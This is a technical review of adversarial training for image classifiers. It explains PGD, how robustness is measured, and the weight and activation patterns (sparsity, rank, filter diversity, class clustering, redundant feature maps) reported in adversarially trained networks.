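# Structural patterns in adversarially trained image classifiers and their relation to robustness

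## Adversarial training and how a pattern can be tested

An image classifier is a function, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier err. The most widely studied countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbed version of each training image that an attack can find within a fixed limit, instead of on the image itself. Networks trained this way withstand many attacks that defeat ordinary ones. They also differ from ordinary networks in their weights, activations and gradients, and researchers have been cataloguing these differences since about 2018. It is harder to establish whether any of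 these differences has much to do with robustness.

Many of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, includes one ordinarily trained network as a reference. That network labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

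### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss L small on average over images x with labels y. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

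Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. With the weights fixed, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which is the problem of attacking the network. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation would fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to find it. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network.

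A norm and a budget ε define the set S. The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest single change, so each colour value may change by at most ε. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. The ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean length, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A value of ε can be interpreted only together with its norm, because the two norms allow different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 attacker may change one colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out. An ℓ∞ attacker may change all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

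### One step of projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. It starts at a random point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Each update starts by computing the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 colour values. The sign of each derivative gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. The update then moves every value by the same small amount α in that direction. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that has changed by more than the budget allows back to the edge of the budget, and returns any value outside the valid colour range to that range.

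*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the now usual CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and the random start moves it to 125. A positive derivative then moves it to 127. A second positive derivative would move it to 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection sets it to 128. Each step uses only the derivative's sign, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

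That last feature is specific to the ℓ∞ norm. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) defines the step for any norm as the direction of length at most 1 that best lines up with the gradient. Under ℓ2, this is the gradient divided by its length, so the pixels with the largest derivatives change the most, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when it exceeds the allowed length.

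After the last step, the network takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. To test how well PGD approximates the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture rests on their failure to find a much higher loss, which is little evidence about other kinds of attack.

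Adversarial training can leave a network with no robustness if it replaces the inner search with a faster approximation. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, and training with it or related methods saves a good deal of computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained with several such methods at a budget of 12/255. One of these networks keeps 80.23% accuracy on unperturbed images but scores 0.00% under a strong attack.

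TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training from 2019, adds a second term to the ordinary loss on the clean image. This term, weighted by a factor β, measures how much the network's output changes when the image is perturbed. Raising β generally increases robustness and lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without any attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the share for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Testers can't search the whole region around an image, so they run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but a better attack might succeed where others failed,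 so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Running more attacks can lower this figure but not raise it.

The bound can be loose. For one network at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 8.88 percentage points.

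Gradient masking can also make a network look more robust than it is. PGD follows the gradient, so it may fail when gradients vanish, change erratically or point in unhelpful directions, even if adversarial examples lie close by. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence with this problem. The defence replaces a network's last layer with one that compares the image to reference points, and it picks some of those points by a discrete choice. A tiny change to the input can flip that choice, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Wang acknowledges that a naive test would give a false sense of security, and so also attacks the defence through surrogate models, including the original last layer.

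The field adopted AutoAttack to address uneven testing. It combines four attacks, needs no tuning by the tester, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. One of the four, Square Attack, uses no gradients. RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack but excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks designed for the particular defence frequently break them. Withstanding AutoAttack still does not prove that a model is robust. RobustBench lists a network with an unusual activation function, k-winners-take-all, at 18.50% under AutoAttack and at 7.40% after a longer run of attacks.

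The top of the table shows the same problem on a smaller scale. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It is a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images, and it reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, raised this network's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. Bunzel (2026) still gives that as the best result in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 leaderboard models. But an attack that replaces MeanSparse's operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu,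 Song and colleagues reported their own measurement of 74.97% for a network of a different design, which the April leaderboard does not include.

### Four questions about a pattern

In this report, a solution pattern is a measurable property of a trained network's weights, activations, gradients or class regions that differs between adversarially trained and standard models. It is easy to confuse "robust networks have this property" with "this property makes them robust". There are four separate questions to ask about a pattern, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

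Testing whether adversarial training produces a pattern requires networks that differ only in their training objective. Carletti and colleagues, for example, compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Comparing several budgets is more informative than comparing a single pair of networks, because an effect of the objective should grow with the budget.

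Testing whether the strength of the pattern tracks robust accuracy across models requires many networks, with a wide range of robust accuracy among the adversarially trained ones. Suppose half of a sample are standard networks with 0% robust accuracy and the other half are adversarially trained networks with 50 to 70%. Any property that separates the two groups will then correlate with robust accuracy, even if it is unrelated to which of the adversarially trained networks resist attack better. Salvatore and colleagues tested their own candidate, the dimension of the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, on 18 networks of varying robust accuracy. A correlation across such a sample would not show that the property causes robustness.

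Testing whether a pattern produces robustness without adversarial training requires imposing it, through a training penalty or a change to the architecture, and then running a strong attack. Gradient masking is a particular problem for this test, because a method that reshapes activations or gradients may make the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of the RobustBench table have clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but none has more than 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of them restricts the hidden representations, and another regularises the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. If a network has the pattern and the attack still succeeds, the pattern is not sufficient for robustness, though it might be necessary.

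One way to test a pattern is to try to derive it from the training objective. The evidence is a theorem, or a toy model simple enough to solve, in which minimising the worst-case loss forces the pattern to arise. Its relevance depends on whether real networks come close enough to meeting the assumptions, such as a linear network or a vanishingly small perturbation budget. A successful derivation would explain why the pattern appears, but the pattern could still be a by-product that doesn't improve robustness when built in by hand.

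### What else differs between the models

All four kinds of evidence are difficult to interpret because adversarially trained networks differ from standard ones, and from each other, in many ways besides the pattern under study.

Carletti and colleagues distinguish the perturbation budget used in training from the one used in testing, which are easy to confuse. If a pattern strengthens as the training budget increases, this does not show that the pattern tracks robust accuracy at a fixed test budget, let alone under another norm.

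Robust accuracy also depends heavily on architecture. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each trained with 100 million synthetic images. The largest reaches 66.10% robust accuracy, a smaller one of the same family 63.38%, and a compact ResNet-18 variant 58.50%. A pattern that only reflected network size would therefore correlate with robust accuracy across these three.

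Extra data can have an effect of similar size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two leaderboard entries with the same architecture, one at 65.87% with additional data and one at 57.14% without. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training mix, and accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with no synthetic images to 73.77% with 90%.

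A comparison of gradient sizes has to allow for the lower confidence of robust networks, which is easy to overlook. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of robust networks at 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, against 95% or more for standard networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at an image carries a factor of one minus the probability given to the true class. That factor is 0.35 at 65% confidence and 0.05 at 95%, so two networks whose class scores responded identically to every pixel could differ sevenfold in the size of their loss gradients.

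Adversarially trained networks also have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Bunzel compared the leaderboard models with standard networks of matching architecture and found an average deficit of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and of 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. About half of the matches across the whole study are only to a related architecture; with exact matches alone, the deficits are 7.92 and 13.96 points. An average over the whole test set therefore includes more misclassified images for the adversarially trained network than for its standard counterpart, and a pattern may reflect these errors. One remedy is to measure only on images that both networks classify correctly. Clean accuracy can also change while robustness barely does. When Wu and colleagues raised β in TRADES from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy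 stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%.

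## Patterns in the weights

A network's weights are fixed after training, so researchers can examine them without choosing a test image or an attack. In a small network, they can inspect most of the weights directly. Mądry and colleagues did this with classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and found that adversarial training had left most of the first layer unused.

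### Thresholds in a digit classifier

One study compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones, which differed from each other only in their random starting weights. The first layer of each network has 32 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results. The adversarially trained networks use only 3 of the 32 filters, and each of these has a single non-zero weight, so it only rescales the image. The layer then adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a pixel with value x, the output is ReLU(αx − β), where α and β are constants, so it is zero unless the pixel is bright enough.

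Such a threshold can erase a perturbation because MNIST images are nearly black and white. The perturbation budget on MNIST is 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. A background pixel with value 0 can rise to 0.3 at most, so its output stays at 0. A stroke pixel with value 1 can fall to 0.7, which lowers its output from 0.7 to 0.4, so this threshold removes the perturbation from the background but not from the stroke. If a second filter has the same α but β at 0.7, and the next layer subtracts its output from the first filter's, every background pixel gives 0 and every stroke pixel gives 0.4, with or without the perturbation. The three filters in the trained networks have different thresholds, so the later layers could perform a similar subtraction.

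Thresholding depends on a gap between dark and bright values that is wider than the attacker can cross, and photographs have no such gap. With a threshold at 128 on the 0 to 255 scale and a budget of 8, an attacker can push any value between 120 and 136 onto or across the threshold, and a photograph has many values in that range. Thresholding also removes shading that a classifier may need to tell a cat from a dog. Even on MNIST, the protection is specific to the ℓ∞ norm, since an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them across the threshold.

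The digit classifiers' second-layer weights also became sparser, with a wider range of values. The output layer's biases, which favour some classes over others regardless of the image, became very uneven, and the pattern was similar in both adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the networks predict easily attacked classes more cautiously. They also tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

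*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same one-weight filters in another small MNIST network. These filters can cause gradient masking, because a ReLU's derivative is zero below the threshold. Networks with such filters are often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. But the number of these filters has no consistent relation to masking or to the model's final performance, and a model with more of them may resist gradient-free attacks better than a model with fewer.

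### Low rank and sparsity in small networks

In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) looked for a broader version of this change and measured both sparsity and rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A layer with a low-rank matrix responds to only a few combinations of its inputs. The matrix's singular values give the strength of the response along a set of perpendicular input directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

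Trained matrices rarely contain exact zeros, so counting is of little use. Langenberg and colleagues use two ratios instead, the effective sparsity and the effective rank:

$$\bar{s}(W)=\frac{\|W\|_1}{\|W\|_F}\qquad\qquad \bar{r}(W)=\frac{\|W\|_*}{\|W\|_F}$$

Here ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. If s weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, the effective sparsity is √s, so a lower value means a sparser matrix, despite the name. For the digit classifier's 20 by 784 input matrix, effective sparsity can range from 1 to about 125, and effective rank from 1 to about 4.5.

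A theorem about linear classifiers gives one reason to expect low rank to help robustness. A linear classifier takes the sign of the score w·x, and an ℓ∞ attack can shift that score by at most ε‖w‖₁. Suppose that all images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The part of w orthogonal to this subspace never affects a clean prediction, but an attacker can exploit that part by moving an image out of the subspace. Projecting w onto the subspace removes it. By the theorem, accuracy then stays the same and robustness does not fall, provided the projection does not raise the effective sparsity. The condition is needed because projection never increases the Euclidean length of w but may spread w over more pixels and so raise ‖w‖₁.

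Langenberg and colleagues trained two small networks on clean images, then continued with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. One was a fully connected network for MNIST with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The other was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. In the fully connected network, effective rank and effective sparsity fell in some of the matrices, most visibly in the input matrix, which looked like noise before adversarial training and showed strongly correlated patterns afterwards. The convolutional network changed less. Effective sparsity fell substantially in both convolutional layers, but effective rank fell only slightly in the second, and more with PGD than with the single-step fast gradient sign method.

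Some of the change in the MNIST network's weights may be due to longer training rather than to the adversarial examples. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but PGD training raised this network's from 95.08% to 96.89%. This suggests that the standard network was not fully trained when the adversarial phase began, so further training on clean images might also have changed its weights.

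To test the reverse, Langenberg and colleagues trained on clean images only and added penalties to the loss on ‖W‖₁ (for sparsity) and the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ (for low rank). They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images on which an attack changes the prediction. It was just under 100% for the standard networks, and the penalties lowered it substantially in both networks. In the convolutional network, the fooling ratio fell further as the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer increased, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.41% without penalties to 89.17% with the sparsity penalty alone and 83.99% with the strongest nuclear-norm penalty added. No combination matched adversarial training, and they conclude that sparsity and low rank do not fully explain its success. All three of their attacks follow gradients, so the test would not have exposed gradient masking.

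Halving every weight halves both penalties but leaves the two ratios, effective rank and effective sparsity, unchanged. The penalised networks may therefore have gained robustness from smaller weights and not from their structure. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) separate structure from scale and reach the opposite conclusion about low rank. They find that low rank, and the concentration of weight in a few neurons, create a small number of very sensitive directions that attacks exploit, even in adversarially trained networks. For example, a matrix with 20 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 4.47. Concentrating the same norm in a single direction gives one singular value of 4.47, and a perturbation along that direction then grows more than four times as much as before. The two results are compatible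 if the 2019 penalties helped mainly by shrinking the weights.

### Filters in large networks

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) examined 71 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboards of RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These models have 13 architectures and contain almost 616 million 3×3 filters. For comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper trained a standard model of each architecture, or used a ready-made one for ImageNet, so many of the 71 share a counterpart. The standard models they trained had no extra data, even where the robust ones did, so some differences may come from the data.

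Three measures describe the patterns in each layer's weights. Sparsity is the share of filters whose largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer, so that they contribute almost nothing. Variance entropy measures the diversity of filter shapes. Each filter is a list of nine numbers, and variance entropy measures how evenly the variance among these lists is spread over the perpendicular directions along which they vary. It is 0 if the filters vary along only one direction and 0.954 if the variance is equal in all nine, as with random weights. Orthogonality compares filterbanks, the stacks of filters that each produce one output channel. It is 1 if all filterbanks in a layer are perpendicular and 0 if they are all parallel, in which case the layer computes the same thing repeatedly at different strengths.

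By these measures, adversarially trained models have fewer dead filters, more diverse shapes and less redundancy. With all filters pooled, a single direction accounts for 67% of the variance in the standard models and 39% in the robust ones. On both CIFAR datasets, the differences grow with depth and peak in the last fifth of the network, where the filters of standard models mostly resemble simple blurs and those of robust models have more varied shapes. On ImageNet, the differences nearly vanish. That could be because the task is harder and standard training already uses the available filters, but the ImageNet models are also smaller, averaging 2.0 million filters compared with 9.1 million for CIFAR-10.

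The first layer is an exception to the gradual trend with depth. In almost all the robust models that Gavrikov and Keuper examined, many first-layer filters compute a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values and ignore the neighbouring pixels. Such a filter, followed by a ReLU, is a colour version of the MNIST threshold. An ℓ∞ perturbation can shift the weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute colour weights, so any region further below the threshold than that gives zero with or without the attack. For one CIFAR-10 model, Gavrikov and Keuper plotted how an attack changed the outputs of several such filters on a picture of a cat, and found that different filters removed the perturbation from the cat, the foreground or the background. Thresholds therefore also appear in networks trained on photographs, but each protects only part of the image, and plots like this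 don't measure how much they add to robust accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the harder training task uses capacity that would otherwise be wasted. They also note that standard ImageNet models have very high-quality filters by these measures without being comparably robust, so filter quality isn't sufficient for robustness. They compared robust and standard models as groups, so their results don't show whether the robust models with the most diverse filters resist attack best.

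### Do the two studies disagree?

One study found that adversarial training makes weights sparser and lower in rank, while the other found that it makes filters less sparse and more diverse. Much of this conflict comes from the studies' different definitions.

| Measure | What it is computed on | Change with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sparsity (Langenberg and colleagues) | Individual weights in a layer | Falls: weight concentrates in fewer entries |
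| Effective rank (Langenberg and colleagues) | Singular values of a layer's matrix | Falls, slightly in the convolutional network |
| Sparsity (Gavrikov and Keuper) | Whole 3×3 filters | Falls: fewer filters are near zero |
| Variance entropy (Gavrikov and Keuper) | Shapes of 3×3 filters | Rises, mainly in deeper layers |
| Orthogonality (Gavrikov and Keuper) | Filterbanks in a layer | Rises, mainly in deeper layers |

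A layer of 32 filters, each with one weight of 1 and eight zeros, has an effective sparsity of √32, or about 5.7, compared with about 17 if all 288 weights were equal. Langenberg and colleagues would therefore call it sparse, but Gavrikov and Keuper would give it a sparsity of zero because none of its filters are dead. Rank and shape diversity can also vary independently. If every output channel uses the same filterbank at a different strength, the layer's matrix has rank one, even if the 3×3 shapes in that filterbank vary widely. If every filter is instead a multiple of the same blur, the variance entropy is zero, but the matrix can still have full rank because the multiples can differ freely between channels.

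The orthogonality result is harder to reconcile with the rank measurements of Langenberg and colleagues, because filterbanks are rows of the matrix whose rank they measured, and rows closer to perpendicular normally give a higher effective rank. Orthogonality doesn't depend on the rows' lengths, so a layer with perpendicular filterbanks could still have a low effective rank if a few were much longer than the rest. But the simpler explanation is that the networks themselves differ. The MNIST classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, with 29 of 32 first-layer filters unused, are sparse by either definition. Small networks on nearly binary images may become robust by discarding most of what they could compute, while large networks on photographs may need filters that standard training leaves unused. Applying all five measures to the same networks at several sizes would test this.

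### Smooth kernels

Other papers describe the first layer in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. A filter amplifies or weakens each frequency separately, and a smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, passes little of the high frequencies. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared the first-layer filters of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet and found that the adversarially trained network had smoother filters. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found the same in another pair of networks, along with more similar weights across the three colour channels. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports smoother filters.

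All three rely on pictures of the kernels in individual models, and their description does not fit well with what Gavrikov and Keuper found in dozens of models. A filter that ignores neighbouring pixels has one large weight surrounded by zeros, so it is far from smooth and passes every frequency equally. Smooth first-layer kernels may therefore be specific to particular architectures or training recipes.

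The 2019 work also tested whether smoothing the first-layer weights improves robustness. Without retraining the network, it increased each weight by ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. With ρ = 1, the standard network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The adversarially trained network's PGD accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.7% at the same ε, but rose from 3.8% to 13.1% when ε was three times as large.

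Even the modest gain in the standard network is open to doubt. The formula adds the neighbours without dividing by their number, so the test greatly changes the scale of the weights as well as smoothing them. Nine equal weights, for example, would all grow ninefold. The smoothed standard network also has the same accuracy, 7.8%, at ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.09. When a larger perturbation budget doesn't lower accuracy, the attack has often stalled because it lacks a useful gradient. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* itself concludes that robust models tend to have smooth kernels but that "the reverse is not always true".

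### Clustering of the classes

The patterns so far concern one layer at a time. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, combined all the layers of a network into a single matrix. They kept the trained weights, removed the ReLUs and batch normalisation layers, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. The resulting network is a linear function of the image, so its derivatives are the same for every input and can be computed with one backward pass per class. These derivatives form a matrix W, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 rows and ten columns, one per class.

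They then compared the columns in pairs:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|_2\,\|W_j\|_2}$$

The cosine of the angle between the weight columns for classes i and j is 1 if any change to the image that raises one class's score raises the other's in proportion, and −1 if it lowers the other's in proportion. In adversarially trained networks, these values form blocks. They are close to 1 among the six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and among the four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Standard networks lack these blocks. Bai and colleagues found this difference with two architectures on CIFAR-10 and with one of them on three other datasets.

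Because all the cosines are near 1 or −1, the ten columns lie almost on one line and W is close to rank one. The linearised network does little more than separate animals from vehicles, so the full network must rely on the removed components to tell a cat from a dog. This limits what can be learned about the original network from W. To check that the pattern isn't an artefact of removing those components, Bai and colleagues also trained two classifiers that were linear from the start. The adversarially trained one also showed the clustering. Its accuracy was 29.21% on clean images and 20.80% under PGD, compared with 39.53% and 4.36% for the standard one. The same division appeared when PGD was used on a full network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The attack often changed the prediction from one animal to another but almost never from a vehicle to an animal.

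Bai and colleagues then tried to strengthen the clustering. Penalising W itself would have required too much computation, so they added a term to adversarial training that penalised differences between the network's output scores for classes in the same group. For the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 84.20% to 85.43% and accuracy under PGD from 50.12% to 52.54%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.63 points, from 46.58% to 47.21%, though it rose by 1.31 points for the last checkpoint, which was less robust to begin with. Pulling the scores of similar classes together may make the loss harder for PGD to maximise, which would explain why the gain was smaller under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Since the penalty acts on outputs, even a real improvement would not show that clustered weights make a network robust.

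### What the weights leave out

Different weights can define the same classifier. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged. That neuron's row now dominates the layer's weight matrix, so the effective rank drops towards 1 although the network's robustness has not changed. Measures that normalise each row, such as orthogonality, avoid this problem but ignore real differences in how strongly neurons respond.

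A weight's value also does not show whether the weight is in use. In the MNIST networks, most second-layer filters take input from first-layer channels that are always zero, so the filters' values have no effect. This was easy to discover with only three active channels. It is harder in a large network, where the set of active neurons changes from image to image and a weight may matter for only some of them.

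The effect of a perturbation also depends on how the sensitive directions of successive layers line up. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper limit for the whole network. The network reaches this limit only if the most sensitive direction of every layer feeds into the most sensitive direction of the next, which Barsbey and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Two networks whose layers have identical singular values can therefore amplify the same attack by very different amounts. Determining how much a network amplifies an attack requires running images through it and measuring the activations.

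## Patterns in the hidden activations

For each input image, every filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers giving the filter's response at each position. These numbers are called activations. Researchers can use them to see which parts of the network respond to a given image and how an attack changes the response.

### Dense and redundant feature maps

Carletti and colleagues measured activations in the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same ℓ2 budgets of 0 to 4, and in ready-made ImageNet networks. The ImageNet networks are ResNets of four sizes, trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.5, 3 and 5, and VGG16, an older convolutional design, trained with budgets of 0 and 3. They also measured versions of the ResNets trained under ℓ∞.

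A feature map is densely active if at least 95% of its activations exceed a chosen threshold. For each block of layers, Carletti and colleagues counted the maps that are densely active for every image in the dataset. Adversarially trained networks have more of these maps than standard ones in every architecture and dataset they examined, and the count mostly rises with the training budget. The ReLU that produces such a map leaves nearly all of its inputs unchanged because they are positive.

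Redundancy was measured by treating each active map as a list of numbers, computing the cosine similarity of every pair, and grouping maps whose similarity exceeds 0.95. A map is redundant if its group contains another map, and the number of groups is the effective number of active channels. For example, if four of ten active maps are near copies of one another and the other six are all different, the block has four redundant maps and seven effective channels. Both the number of redundant maps and the average similarity increase with the training budget, most clearly in the larger networks. Wide standard networks also have more redundant maps than narrow ones, so width has a separate effect.

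The measured redundancy may partly reflect the density of the maps. Cosine similarity depends on the average level of two maps as well as on their patterns. If two maps have unrelated patterns but the same mean m and standard deviation s, their similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). When s is a fifth of m, the similarity is about 0.96, so the pair counts as redundant. Two maps that are positive nearly everywhere can therefore pass the threshold without carrying the same information. Subtracting each map's mean before comparing them would separate redundancy from density.

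Adversarially trained networks can have both redundant feature maps and the more diverse filters that Gavrikov and Keuper found, because different filters can produce the same output if their inputs are similar. For example, if two input channels are identical, a filter that copies the first and a filter that copies the second are perpendicular but produce the same feature map. Redundancy can therefore persist from one layer to the next even when the weights are varied.

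Carletti and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity, because nearly linear channels can express fewer functions and near copies add nothing new. They also suggest that the always-active maps act as gates that scale the other maps, in a simple form of attention. They tested neither idea, but merging each group of redundant maps into one and measuring the accuracy would directly test the first.

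Lower clean accuracy is a confound here too, since on CIFAR-10 it falls from 88.34% at a budget of 0.5 to 46.54% at a budget of 4. Both counts also treat the channel as the unit of representation, but under the superposition account a feature is a direction spread over many channels.

### Fragile information in the last hidden layer

The last hidden layer feeds a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of features. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that retraining this classifier on clean images leaves robust accuracy unchanged, but they checked only one model. Carletti and colleagues repeated the test on many models. They froze the earlier layers of each adversarially trained network, reset the last layer to random weights and trained it for 15 epochs on clean images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with each network attacked using the same perturbation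 budget as in its training.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34 | 88.78 | 68.30 | 67.16 |
| 1 | 80.14 | 82.53 | 51.44 | 46.77 |
| 2 | 64.43 | 72.23 | 33.38 | 20.36 |
| 3 | 59.25 | 67.69 | 22.85 | 8.71 |
| 4 | 46.54 | 56.48 | 16.26 | 4.87 |

At a budget of 3, retraining raises clean accuracy by 8.44 points and lowers robust accuracy by 14.14 points, to well under half its original value. The effect is small at the usual budget of 0.5. It is also weaker on ImageNet, where retraining a ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 raises clean accuracy from 62.83% to 64.06% and lowers robust accuracy from 38.94% to 34.53%. The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a step size of 1, twice the smallest budget, so the search was coarse at that budget and the robust accuracies in the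 first row may be too high.

The frozen layers are the same before and after, so the representation must contain features that help to classify clean images but that an attack can easily change. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and two features both equal 1 on a picture of a cat. An attack can lower the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 3. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 1, which the attack reduces to 0.5. A classifier that adds the two scores 2, which the attack reduces to −1.5. Training on clean images favours using both features if the second is sometimes right where the first is wrong. Adversarial training gives the second feature little weight in the last layer. Changes in that feature then have little effect on the training loss, so training does little to make the earlier layers compute it more stably.

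It is less clear why such features exist. Carletti and colleagues suggest that attacks early in training are too weak to be informative, and that the network may then settle irreversibly into a solution that is not ideal for robustness. Alternatively, the features may not need to be learned, since even a network with random weights passes on much information about its input. Training only a final layer on top of untrained layers would show how much accuracy is possible without learned features.

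Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, had earlier approached the same issue through Fisher information, which measures how strongly the representation z responds to small changes in the image x. For a small perturbation δ of length ε, they derive

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1(x)$$

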